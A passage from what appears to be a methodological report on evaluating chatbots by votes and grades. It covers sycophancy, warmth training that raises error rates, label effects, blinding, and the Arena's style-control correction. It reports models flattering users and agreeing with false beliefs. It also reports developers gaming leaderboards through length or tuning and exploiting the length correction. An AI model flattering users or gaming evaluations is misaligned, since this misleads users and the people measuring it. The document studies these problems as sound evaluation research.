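*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that validation improves ratings only up to a point. The researchers wrote replies to personal and workplace conflicts at five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. People rated the replies as more sycophantic as the intended level rose. Their ratings of the replies' favourable qualities rose from critical to neutral or affirmative replies, then mostly fell once the replies became sycophantic.

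If grades follow a curve like this, an experiment with two versions can show a gain, a loss or no change, depending on which two points on the curve it compares. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with outright criticism and found a gain. Bharadwaj and colleagues may have found no clear effect of flattery in their counterfactual pairs because both versions were near the top of the curve.

That null result may also have occurred because the raters had no stake in the opinions they saw. The prompts in those pairs stated somebody else's opinion, about modern art for example, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants either talked about their own quarrel or imagined that the quarrel was theirs. A crowdworker who grades a stranger's conversation is more like the raters with no stake, and a visitor to a voting site who types their own prompt is more like Cheng and colleagues' participants.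 Votes from users should therefore be more exposed to flattery than grades from third parties, but none of these experiments compares the two kinds of rater directly.

An organiser can check whether raters favour answers that share their views, and this doesn't require rewriting the answers. Each rater states their view on the question before grading, then answers a few items afterwards on how far the answer agreed with them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) has four such items, rated from 1 to 7, including "The advisor reassured me that my initial plan was good" and a reverse-scored item on whether the advice contradicted the person's first opinion. If the same answer gets higher grades from raters who share its view than from raters who don't, agreement is affecting the grades. On factual questions, the organiser can then check how often the favoured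 answers were wrong.

### Warm models make more mistakes

Warmer answers may be worse, unlike longer ones, which are often better. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style that was meant to keep the content. They then trained two Llama models, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. They tested the models on 500 questions each about trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 about conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marks against human ones.

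The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of the questions, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract are well above this average, which is for plain questions. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's illustration, a sad user says the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

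Any training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models' shorter answers don't explain the increase in their error rates either, since it still averaged 7 points after adjustment for length.

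This experiment shows that warmth can be a misleading guide to accuracy. It does not show that people prefer the less accurate model, because nobody graded the answers for overall quality. Removing the warmth before grading would give raters one less reason to overlook mistakes in the answers.

The result also matters for making counterfactual pairs for persona. Asking a chatbot to answer the question again "warmly" may change the facts along with the tone. In a preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the same researchers tested this on two models by asking for warmth in the instructions instead of training for it. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than it did with training, but the drop reached 14 points for Qwen-32B when the user had stated a false belief. It is safer to rewrite only the tone of a finished answer, with the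 usual check that both versions make the same claims.

Researchers have not settled whether warmth must reduce accuracy. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, address a similar question about safety and report that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak, that is, to talk into producing harmful output. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, had found that their warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang suspect that the training conversations, rather than warmth itself, may be the cause, and they propose conversations in which a disagreeable user gets a warm reply that calms the exchange. If they are right, warmth could accompany errors in one company's model but not in another's, so a grader could not use it as a warning sign.

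### The effect of a label

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether model names sway AI judges. They did not test this with people because they assumed people were unlikely to be influenced.

Names did affect the AI judges' verdicts. GPT-4 saw each pair of answers in both orders. With neutral labels, it contradicted itself in 23% of pairs by choosing the first answer both times or the last answer both times. With real model names, that rose to 79%. Koo and colleagues allow that random names might have had a similar effect, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 favoured a particular company.

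In one test, 75 crowdworkers compared answers from two anonymous systems after reading a made-up claim that 85% of people believed one of them was better. Each pair appeared twice, with the claim attached to a different system each time. The workers followed the claim both times in 47% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. In a separate test, the claim was replaced with an irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that a system likes apples and oranges, and workers chose the mentioned system both times in 35% of pairs. So mentioning a system may attract some votes, and claiming that it is popular seems to attract more. A famous model name could have a similar effect. Organisers who hide names should also hide rankings and vote counts, since these show which systems are popular.

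Cheng and colleagues tested how a source label affects people's ratings. The replies were identical and all came from an AI, but participants who believed a person had written them rated their quality 0.64 points higher (95% interval 0.30 to 0.99), about two thirds of the effect of approval in the same experiment. Moral trust was also 1.09 points higher, and trust in the adviser's competence was 0.56 points higher.

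Participants who thought an AI had written the advice trusted it less, but the label did not significantly change how the advice affected them. The approving reply still convinced them that they had been in the right. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that warnings about sycophancy also changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. A low grade for an answer labelled as AI is therefore weak evidence that the answer would have little influence on its readers.

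It is unclear how far the preference for human advisers extends. People may particularly want to hear from another person about personal quarrels, while an "AI" label might do no harm, or even help, on a question about spreadsheets. The title of *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* seems to contradict the label experiment. But AI and human advisers may also give different advice, so a preference between them does not isolate the effect of the label.

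A human-or-AI label also differs from a model's name, which is the label that matters most for a leaderboard. An organiser can cheaply test the effect of model names on their own raters by randomly assigning two names to each pair of answers and counting how often the answer with the better-known name wins. Because the names are assigned at random, differences in quality cancel out, and raters who ignore names will choose the answer with the better-known name about half the time. The earlier guideline of about 400 votes applies to this test too. The organiser needs to tell the raters afterwards that the names were false, as Cheng and colleagues told their participants about the AI's assigned stance.

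### Hiding the source

When the answers exist before grading starts, the organiser can search them for clues to which system wrote them and delete those clues. These include product and company names, statements about who built the system or when its training ended, and stock openings and sign-offs that only one system uses. The same rule should apply to all the answers, including those written by people. Someone should keep the originals and a record of each deletion.

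These cues are harder to hide in live conversations, because nobody can edit a reply before the user reads it. On the Arena site, Chiang and colleagues drew two systems at random for each comparison and showed their names only after the vote. A user could still ask a chatbot who made it, so the researchers removed conversations that contained words such as "GPT", "Claude" or "OpenAI".

Such a filter also removes conversations in which the user only asked about OpenAI. It removes more votes for a system that often names itself than for one that rarely does, and those votes may not be typical of the rest. An organiser should report how many votes the filter removed for each system and check whether the ranking changes after dropping only the votes cast after the name appeared. In a multi-turn conversation, that requires knowing at which turn the name appeared and whether the rater had already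 decided.

The two answers in each comparison need a random order and newly assigned neutral labels. If one system is always "Model A", raters will soon learn that its answers are chatty, and their opinion of the early answers will affect how they grade later ones.

Anonymous voting doesn't hide a model's persona. In April 2025 the Arena ranked an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that had been tuned for chat. Voters who can't see the name Meta can still reward a conversational manner, and a developer can tune for that manner without anyone recognising the model. The resulting rank applies to the tuned version and is little guide to another version in the same family that writes differently, so a leaderboard entry needs to specify exactly which version people voted on and whether the public can use it.

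### Recognising an author without a name

Writing can reveal its author even after all names are removed. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested this with five admissions officers at an American master's programme in public policy. Each officer read up to 100 real application essays, half probably written by people and half probably by AI. The officers rated each essay on two six-point scales, one for quality and one for how likely it was that an AI had written it.

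The officers' suspicions were better than guesswork but far from reliable. Given one AI essay and one human essay at random, an officer would rate the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time (95% interval 65% to 75%), compared with 50% for guessing. GPTZero, a commercial detector, determined which essays counted as AI-written. It flagged almost none of the essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, so it rarely mislabels human writing, but it may miss some AI writing.

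Officers also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written. This remained true after Isley and colleagues adjusted for the applicant's background, whether the essay really was AI-written, and essay quality as scored by an AI model. The suspicion may have lowered the grade, or officers may have suspected AI because an essay seemed hollow in a way the AI scores missed. The programme had also forbidden AI, so some of the penalty may be for breaking a rule, which would not apply to raters who know they are grading chatbots.

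The 70% figure does not apply to telling one chatbot from another, which is a different task. People who use one system every day may still learn to recognise its usual openings and list layout, and software can detect patterns too subtle for a reader to notice. This weakens anonymous voting, because a voter who recognises a system can vote for or against the system itself rather than judge its answer.

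Having one model paraphrase all the answers would give them a more uniform voice but would not make them strictly anonymous. The original author's choice of points, examples and order can survive a change of wording. GPTZero also counts human text as AI-written if an AI has rewritten it, so the rewriter leaves marks of its own.

The practical answer is to measure how well the blinding worked. Once all the grades are in, each rater sees a sample of the answers again and guesses which system wrote each one. Asking any earlier would set raters looking for clues. The organiser then compares the share of correct guesses with the share that chance would produce:

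chance = g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + …

Here s₁ is the first system's share of the answers in the sample and g₁ is its share of the guesses, and so on for the other systems. The formula matters because raters guess famous names more often. Suppose one of two systems wrote 70% of the answers and raters name it 80% of the time. They would be right in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases without recognising anything, and anyone comparing their score with 50% would wrongly conclude that the blinding had failed. Showing equal numbers of answers from each system avoids the problem, because chance accuracy is then 50% for two systems and 10% for ten, whatever names the raters prefer.

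If raters guess which system wrote each answer no better than chance, their beliefs about the source cannot have consistently favoured any one system, although they may have added noise. Guesses that beat chance are harder to interpret, because raters may have recognised the writing or may have guessed from the grade, assuming that the better answer came from the better-known company. Asking raters what they based their guesses on helps to distinguish these explanations and also reveals identifying phrases that the first round of cleaning missed. Even if raters recognised the writing, this may not have changed their grades, and the test with randomly attached names can settle whether it did.

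## Correcting for length and style after the votes are in

Even when the systems' names are hidden, raters can still react to an answer's length and layout. Statistical control corrects for those reactions afterwards. The best-known version is the Arena's "style control", which Li and colleagues introduced in August 2024.

### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

Style control adds a second term, Zγ, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

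P(left answer wins) = sigmoid(Xβ + Zγ)

The sigmoid is the function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) from the basic formula. X has a 1 for the left system, a −1 for the right system and a 0 for every other system, so Xβ is the left system's strength minus the right system's. Z holds the differences between the two answers in length, headings, list items and bold type, and γ holds one coefficient for each. The analyst fits β and γ together using the same rule as for strengths alone.

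β now gives the models' strengths when their answers have the same style. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method to rate models from votes, a gap of 100 points means the stronger model should win 64% of votes when the two answers don't differ in style. Each coefficient in γ is the increase in the left answer's log-odds of winning when it has one more unit of the corresponding feature.

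The length feature starts as a proportion:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the pair's total length because the same gap matters more between short answers. The two freezer answers had 72 and 26 words, so the feature is 46/98, or 0.47. Few readers would notice the same 46-word gap between answers of 1,046 and 1,000 words, where the feature is only 0.02.

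The formula gives odd results for headings, lists and bold type because many answers have none. If the first answer has headings and the second has none, the result is the maximum value of 1, whether the first has one heading or ten. If neither has a heading, the formula divides zero by zero, and the analyst has to enter 0 instead.

The last step puts all the features on a common scale. *RSI Arena* standardises each one over all the comparisons, so one unit equals one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. If the standard deviation for length were 0.3, one unit would mean that one answer was nearly twice as long as the other. The size of the unit depends on the answers in the data, and for length it is small when all the systems write at similar length. Coefficients from two leaderboards are therefore comparable only if both publish their standard deviations.

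In April 2025 the Arena's length coefficient was 0.2381. If two systems are equally strong, so that Xβ is zero, and their answers differ only in that the left one is one unit longer, the predicted chance that the left answer wins is sigmoid(0.2381), or about 56%. Multiplying the coefficient by 400/ln(10), the factor of about 174 that Zilinskas and colleagues use, converts it to leaderboard points, so one unit of extra length is worth about 41 points. A system whose answers are typically half a unit longer than its rivals' would lose about 21 points under the correction.

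The analyst can estimate γ, the length coefficient, from the votes because the same two systems meet many times, with different relative lengths each time. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the estimate rises. The analyst then uses it to adjust for the average difference in length between the systems. This assumes that length is linked to votes in the same way whether it varies from prompt to prompt or differs on average between systems, which may not be true. For example, a system's answers may be unusually long on prompts that it handles well, which is little evidence about whether a system that is wordy on every prompt gains from it. If a system's answers are always longer than its rivals' by about the same proportion, its own votes provide almost no evidence about how it would do at equal length, and its adjusted strength depends on the link between length and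 votes for other systems.

### Which systems rose and fell

LMSYS, the research group that started the Arena, published the original version of Li and colleagues' post as *Does style matter?*, which gives the rankings before and after correction. The ranked systems are now obsolete, but their changes in rank show how much a correction can matter. Several systems could share a rank, so a move of a few places may reflect only a small change in strength.

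| System | Uncorrected rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two small, cheap models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the correction and fell well behind it afterward. The pattern was similar on the Arena's harder prompts, where Grok-2 mini fell from 5th to 13th, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its tables show that model staying in 6th place overall and gaining only one place on the harder prompts.

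Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. Yet correcting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up only two places, and also correcting for formatting moved it up four more. The small formatting coefficients can add up because an answer in plain prose usually lacks headings, lists and bold type all together.

### Adding tone and emoji

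In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method by adding the number of emoji and the tone of each system's answers. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the tone into five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive", and instructed it to judge the chatbot's manner and ignore how cheerful or gloomy the subject was.

The last column of the table converts each coefficient to points per unit, assuming Chen and colleagues scaled every feature the same way as length.

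| Feature | Coefficient, August 2024 | Coefficient, April 2025 | Approximate points per unit, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.2381 | 41 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.0290 | 5 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.0201 | 3 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.0135 | 2 |
| Emoji | – | −0.0039 | −1 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.0285 | 5 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.0146 | 3 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.0258 | −4 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.0428 | −7 |
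| Very negative tone | – | −0.0034 | −1 |

The length coefficient hardly changed in eight months, and no other feature came close to it. Emoji had almost no separate effect.

Chen and colleagues also found that answers with a very positive tone won about 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Positive answers beat neutral ones 59% of the time. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which the researchers suggest came from users who had asked for harsh replies with prompts such as "Roast me".

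These win rates suggest a much larger effect of tone than the coefficients do. A 64% win rate is a log-odds difference of 0.56. The coefficients for very positive and neutral tone are only 0.054 apart, so tone alone could explain the win rate only if the answers differed by about ten standard deviations on both features. The win rates aren't adjusted for other differences, and very positive answers may have come from stronger systems, been longer, or replied to prompts that called for enthusiasm. When Chen and colleagues dropped length and formatting from the regression, the gap between the two tone coefficients grew from 0.054 to 0.088, which suggests that very positive answers tended to be longer or more heavily formatted. The small coefficients are also consistent with the tone experiment in the previous section, where rewriting advice in a close friend's voice had no significant effect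 on quality ratings.

After the full correction for length, formatting and tone, Grok-3 and the chat-tuned Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Because the correction covered all three together, the falls don't show that voters had rewarded those two systems for their warmth.

### What the Arena corrects for now

*RSI Arena* reports that the style-controlled ranking has been the Arena's default view since May 2025, and it lists the same four features that Li and colleagues chose. Visitors to the text leaderboard therefore see model strengths already adjusted for length, headings, lists and bold type.

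The default ranking does not appear to adjust for tone. Chen and colleagues planned to add sentiment control to every category, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers July 2025 to October 2026, records no such addition. The main ranking therefore probably still includes any votes a system gained through enthusiasm or flattery.

In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it made the uncorrected Bradley–Terry ranking the default on its leaderboard for systems that search the web while it studied the difference.

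In May 2026 Arena added corrections for two new biases unrelated to style. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen systems. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and systems from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression, as it had for length.

Correcting for position is much safer than correcting for length. The side of the screen an answer appears on is unrelated to its content, so subtracting the effect cannot take away credit the answer earned. The company feature is less clear-cut. A system may do better after its own company's earlier turns because users like that company, or because its reply fits the conversation better.

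Organisers can try these corrections with *Arena-Rank*, the free software behind LMArena's leaderboards, which includes a worked example with style control. Estimating new coefficients is better than reusing the Arena's, because the raters, prompts and answers will all differ.

### The version for an AI judge

The Arena adapted its method from a correction for AI judges in AlpacaEval. In this automatic test, GPT-4 Turbo compares a system's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the percentage of comparisons the system wins. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimated what that percentage would be if both answers had the same length.

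"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" fits a model that predicts each of the AI judge's verdicts from three terms: the system's general strength, the difference in length between the two answers, and how hard the prompt is for the baseline. Extra words count for less as the length gap grows. After fitting the model, the method sets the length term to zero, recalculates the system's chance of winning on every prompt, and averages the results.

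Researchers tested the correction by telling several systems to be brief or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline system's uncorrected score against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% for brief answers to 64.3% for detailed ones. The correction narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It worked less well for some other systems. With the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap between brief and detailed answers shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 percentage points. Part of the remaining gap may be deserved, because shortening an answer can remove useful content.

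The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to the Arena's. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 systems. This means a system's positions in the two rankings typically differed by about two places instead of about four. Dubois and colleagues give a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement, so chance could explain it but probably doesn't.

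This result shows closer agreement with the Arena, not greater accuracy. The Arena ranking used as the standard came from human votes without any style correction, and Li and colleagues later found that those votes also tended to go to longer answers. The AI judge probably favoured long answers more than the voters did, since otherwise removing the effect of length from its verdicts would not have brought the two rankings closer. A judge that favoured length exactly as much as the voters did might match the Arena even better without being any more accurate. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its users may focus on surface features instead of qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy.

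Their account of AlpacaEval's history gives a good reason to correct for length. Its designers originally did not correct its preference for longer answers because people showed a similar preference in the data they had examined. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making their systems wordier.

### When the correction takes away merit

Both methods rely on observational data, in which nobody assigned the lengths at random. Correcting for length can therefore also remove credit that answers earned for their content, and an invented example shows how much.

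Systems A and B answer the same 100 prompts. A's answer contains more correct information on 80 of them, and B's does on the other 20. The more informative answer is always longer, by the same proportion. Raters ignore length, vote for the more informative answer 70% of the time, and miss the difference in the rest.

| | Comparisons | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer and more informative | 80 | 56 | 24 |
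| B's answer is longer and more informative | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 62 | 38 |

Without correction, A leads by 62 votes to 38, a gap of about 85 points. With style control, the analyst enters the length feature as +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is. A wins 70% of the votes when its answer is longer and 30% when B's is. Because these rates are equally far from 50%, the best fit is a length coefficient of 0.85 and no difference in strength between A and B. The corrected ranking therefore puts A level with B, even though A gave better answers on four prompts out of five.

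Suppose instead the raters had ignored the information and voted for the longer answer 70% of the time. The table would be identical, and removing A's lead would be correct. Nothing in these votes distinguishes the two cases, and collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't help.

Data in which length and information vary independently does help. The counterfactual pairs described earlier are one source, and they suggest that the Arena's coefficient reflects more than a preference for extra words. If one unit of length were a proportional difference of 0.3, the coefficient of 0.2381 would predict that the long freezer answer wins about 59% of votes against the plain one. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, padded answers won only about a third of the decided pairs. The comparison is rough because the raters and prompts were different, but it makes it likely that the correction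 removes some credit for content along with credit for length.

An organiser can also have experts count the correct and relevant points in a sample of answers, then add the difference between the two answers' counts to the regression. If the length coefficient falls sharply, length was mostly a proxy for content. The analyst should then subtract only the remaining length effect and keep the effect of content in the scores. This works only if the sample includes enough pairs in which the longer answer is not the more informative one.

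Over-correction can also reward bad short answers. A one-line refusal is far shorter than almost any full reply, so correcting for length offsets some of the votes it lost, whether or not the refusal was justified. Li and colleagues mention that an analyst could also correct for words associated with refusal. That would further reduce the penalty for refusing, which makes sense only if the organiser does not want the ranking to reflect how often systems refuse.

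Dubois and colleagues worried that developers might exploit the correction. Because they fit a separate length coefficient for each system, a developer could deliberately shorten its system's bad answers. Low scores would then go with short answers, and the correction would attribute the scores to length and restore the lost credit. To prevent this, they slightly penalise large length coefficients, so that the fitting procedure attributes poor results to the system first and to length only for what the system doesn't explain. The Arena uses one length coefficient for all systems, which is harder for a single developer to manipulate.

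### Cues that are not on the list

A correction removes only the effects of features that the analyst measures. The Arena's four features were probably chosen partly because they are easy to count, but they don't include confident wording, technical vocabulary or flattery. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another leaderboard based on people's votes, which corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting. People may mark an answer down if they wait longer for it. But a system may be slow because it works through a problem before replying, so a correction for loading time can go wrong in the same way as one for length.

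Leaving a feature out of a regression can also distort the coefficients of the features that remain. When Li and colleagues left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to have more lists and the list coefficient picked up part of the effect of length. The coefficients in the full version may likewise include the effects of cues that nobody measured. If long answers also tend to sound more confident, some of the length coefficient of 0.2381 may reflect confidence. The regression therefore doesn't show that length itself is the reason a system lost points.

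### One coefficient for every task and every rater

The right length depends on the request. On a leaderboard where half the prompts ask for a quick fact and half ask for an explanation, raters might dislike extra length in the first half, with a coefficient of −0.2, and welcome it in the second, with one of 0.6. A single coefficient for all the prompts would be about 0.2. On the quick questions, a wordy system would lose votes for its length, and the correction would then lower its score further, as if length had helped it. On the explanations, the correction would be too small. Fitting a separate coefficient for each kind of task avoids this, provided each has enough votes. Arena's decision to treat search separately follows the same reasoning.

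The coefficient may also depend on who is grading. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, then measured how well the models predicted three other sets of judgements, with and without the Arena's four style features. Adding the features made a substantial difference for Chatbot Arena votes and for judgements by GPT-4, but almost none for HelpSteer2, where several trained people judged each answer using written guidelines.

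The researchers suggest that careful annotation makes judgements less sensitive to style. HelpSteer2 also uses different prompts and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the raters. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to apply the Arena's length coefficient to grades from trained experts. If those experts already gave little weight to length, the correction would create a bias against long answers. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI reward models. Its method measures how strongly a model's scores vary with length, confidence and other attributes in each new dataset, and corrects only for those that matter there.

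### Scores instead of votes

Organisers who collect scores can correct for length with a mixed-effects model. For human graders it could take this form:

score = system + task + rater + b × (words − reference length)

The task and rater terms adjust for hard prompts and harsh graders, so that a system doesn't score lower just because it got more of either. The model pulls extreme estimates of these terms towards the average. The coefficient b is the change in score for each extra word, and the analyst reports each system's predicted score at the reference length. If b were 0.05 points per 100 words on a five-point scale, a system whose answers averaged 300 words above the reference would lose 0.15 points.

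Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026), in *NoeVera*, tested a research assistant that helps people configure the software that runs language models. Two AI judges scored each answer against reference points on a scale from 0 to 1, and another grader settled large disagreements. The researchers then used a mixed-effects model to adjust all the scores to a common answer length of 1,240 words. This changed the scores by less than 0.01 and left the ranking the same. The change was small compared with the gap between their best system, which scored 0.80 overall, and a general-purpose agent with the same tools, which scored 0.62.

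A tiny adjustment can mean that the judges didn't reward length, or that all the systems wrote answers of about the same length, leaving little to correct. The first is plausible here, because a judge who has to look for specific points has less room to reward extra words. Readers need b, its confidence interval, and each system's average length to tell which explanation is right. Organisers should publish these figures even when the adjustment doesn't change the ranking.

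Human graders also scored one eighth of the tasks and agreed well with the AI judges, but both could share a length bias. A length adjustment would not have caught any of the six items that Guha Neogi and colleagues removed from the scoring rubric after reviewing it by hand. Those items gave credit for using a tool instead of for using the evidence correctly.

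## Removing length and style before grading, and testing whether accuracy rises

Removing length and style cues before grading lets an organiser test whether raters become more accurate, which correcting the scores afterwards can't do. If an expert has already confirmed errors in some of the answers, the organiser can count how often raters catch them with and without the cues.

Organisers can remove length and style cues by limiting the length of answers when the system writes them, choosing pairs of similar length, displaying plain text, or rewriting every answer in one style. Each method can remove other things besides the cue.

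### Limiting length when the system writes

The simplest way to control length and format is to specify them in the prompt. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and reported that the models could follow the instruction.

A maximum word count doesn't make answers equal in length, though. If one system writes 40 words and another writes 98, the Arena's length feature is 0.42, nearly as large as the 0.47 for the plain and long freezer answers. A range of 80 to 100 words keeps the feature to about 0.11 or less.

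A system limited to 100 words per answer must leave out some content, and a caveat is easy to drop because the answer still reads as complete without it. The grades then measure how well each system writes short answers. That suits an organiser whose product shows short answers. For other organisers, the test covers a kind of answer that users will rarely see, and a system whose strength is thoroughness loses its advantage.

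### Choosing pairs of similar length

An organiser can instead leave every answer as written and use only the pairs that are close in length. Requiring the length feature to stay below 0.1, for instance, means the longer answer is at most 22% longer. The answers keep their caveats and errors, as well as their formatting and tone.

Matching answers by length distorts the sample. Suppose system A usually writes 100 words and system B usually writes 250. Their answers match in length only on prompts where A wrote more than usual or B wrote less. If A writes long answers mainly to hard questions, the matched pairs will contain too many hard questions, and A's win rate on those pairs may differ considerably from its overall win rate. An organiser should report what share of each system's answers remained after matching, and on which kinds of prompt.

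Researchers can match answers for length without dropping any prompts by generating several answers per prompt from each system and comparing the two closest in length, one from each system. But the chosen answers are then no longer typical of the systems that wrote them. Matching also doesn't help when raters score one answer at a time.

### Displaying plain text

A short program can consistently remove heading, bullet and bold formatting from every answer without changing the words. This makes plain-text display the easiest method and, for ordinary prose, the safest. The program must also delete the formatting symbols, because graders could tell from leftover asterisks which answers had been formatted.

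Removing an answer's formatting leaves much of its style in place. Without bold type and bullets, the "Verdict: definitely safe" version of the freezer answer still includes terms like thermal retention and residual ice crystals, still sounds certain, and still has clipped phrases that read like a list.

Some layout carries meaning, and stripping it breaks the answer. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop, so removing it can stop a working program from running. A table stripped of its layout becomes a string of numbers with no columns, and a repair guide no longer shows which step a sub-step belongs to. It makes sense to keep the original formatting of code, tables and nested steps for all systems, or to leave those prompts out of the blinded part of the exercise.

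### Rewriting every answer in one style

Rewriting the answers removes the most style and length cues. One editor or language model puts every answer into the same plain prose, with the same tone and little formatting, and can aim for a common length. Rewriting also does the most damage to the answers' content, because the rewriter edits every sentence.

A claim's certainty is especially likely to change when a model paraphrases it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings. They then used an AI judge, which they had checked against 129 people, to compare how certain each original and its paraphrase sounded. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty. Across the scientific and medical tasks, most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to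 2 times as often as they lowered it. One paraphrase presented lung disease as the explanation for what a scan showed, when the original radiology report had given it only as a possible explanation.

Telling the models to preserve certainty, keep the meaning and add no unsupported content only reduced the share of altered paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so they roughly cancelled out in the average even though two in five sentences were still wrong. Larger models were not reliably better. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in the medical sentences, where Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An organiser who dislikes a rewrite is therefore better off starting again from the original than paraphrasing the rewrite.

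Belem and colleagues tested scientific and medical text, so the rates for chatbot answers may differ. The direction of their result is still worrying, because crowdworkers missed many errors in assertive answers. A rewriter that makes the wording more assertive could make errors harder to catch in the condition meant to help raters catch them.

A rewriter can also improve an answer. If it corrects a wrong date or a contradiction as readily as GPT-4o fixed typos, the original system gets credit for accuracy it didn't have. Improved prose is harder to notice than a corrected date. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that human raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had improved, especially for clarity and excitement, although they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases. Putting every answer through the same rewriter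 does not benefit every system equally, because a muddled answer has more to gain than a clear one. Raters also can't judge the original's clarity or notice flattery that the rewriter has removed.

Despite this damage, a rewrite still leaves traces of the model that wrote the answer. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of the four open models had written an answer. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier was right 96.3% of the time on ordinary answers, 93.0% under the 100-word limit and 91.4% when the models were told to use plain text only. The researchers also report accuracy above 90% after another model had rephrased the answers. They suggest that the content differs too, with ChatGPT, for example, tending towards detailed explanation and Claude towards brevity.

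The classifier was trained on 10,000 answers per model, far more than a rater will read, so people would do worse. The guessing test described earlier can measure how much worse.

### Checking that the content survived

Checking an altered answer against its original takes two people. One lists every claim, warning, condition and hedge in the original, then does the same for the altered version. A second person, who took no part in the rewriting, compares the lists. Here is an invented rewrite of the plain freezer answer:

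Food in a full freezer stays frozen for 48 hours if the door stays shut. Food that still contains ice crystals can be refrozen.

It reads well, and a quick glance would pass it. The lists show two losses.

| Item | Original | Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Yes, the food is safe | None | Lost |
| Claim | A full freezer keeps food frozen | The same | Kept |
| Hedge | "About" 48 hours | 48 hours | Lost |
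| Condition | If nobody opens it | If the door stays shut | Kept |
| Claim | Food with ice crystals can go back in the freezer | The same | Kept |

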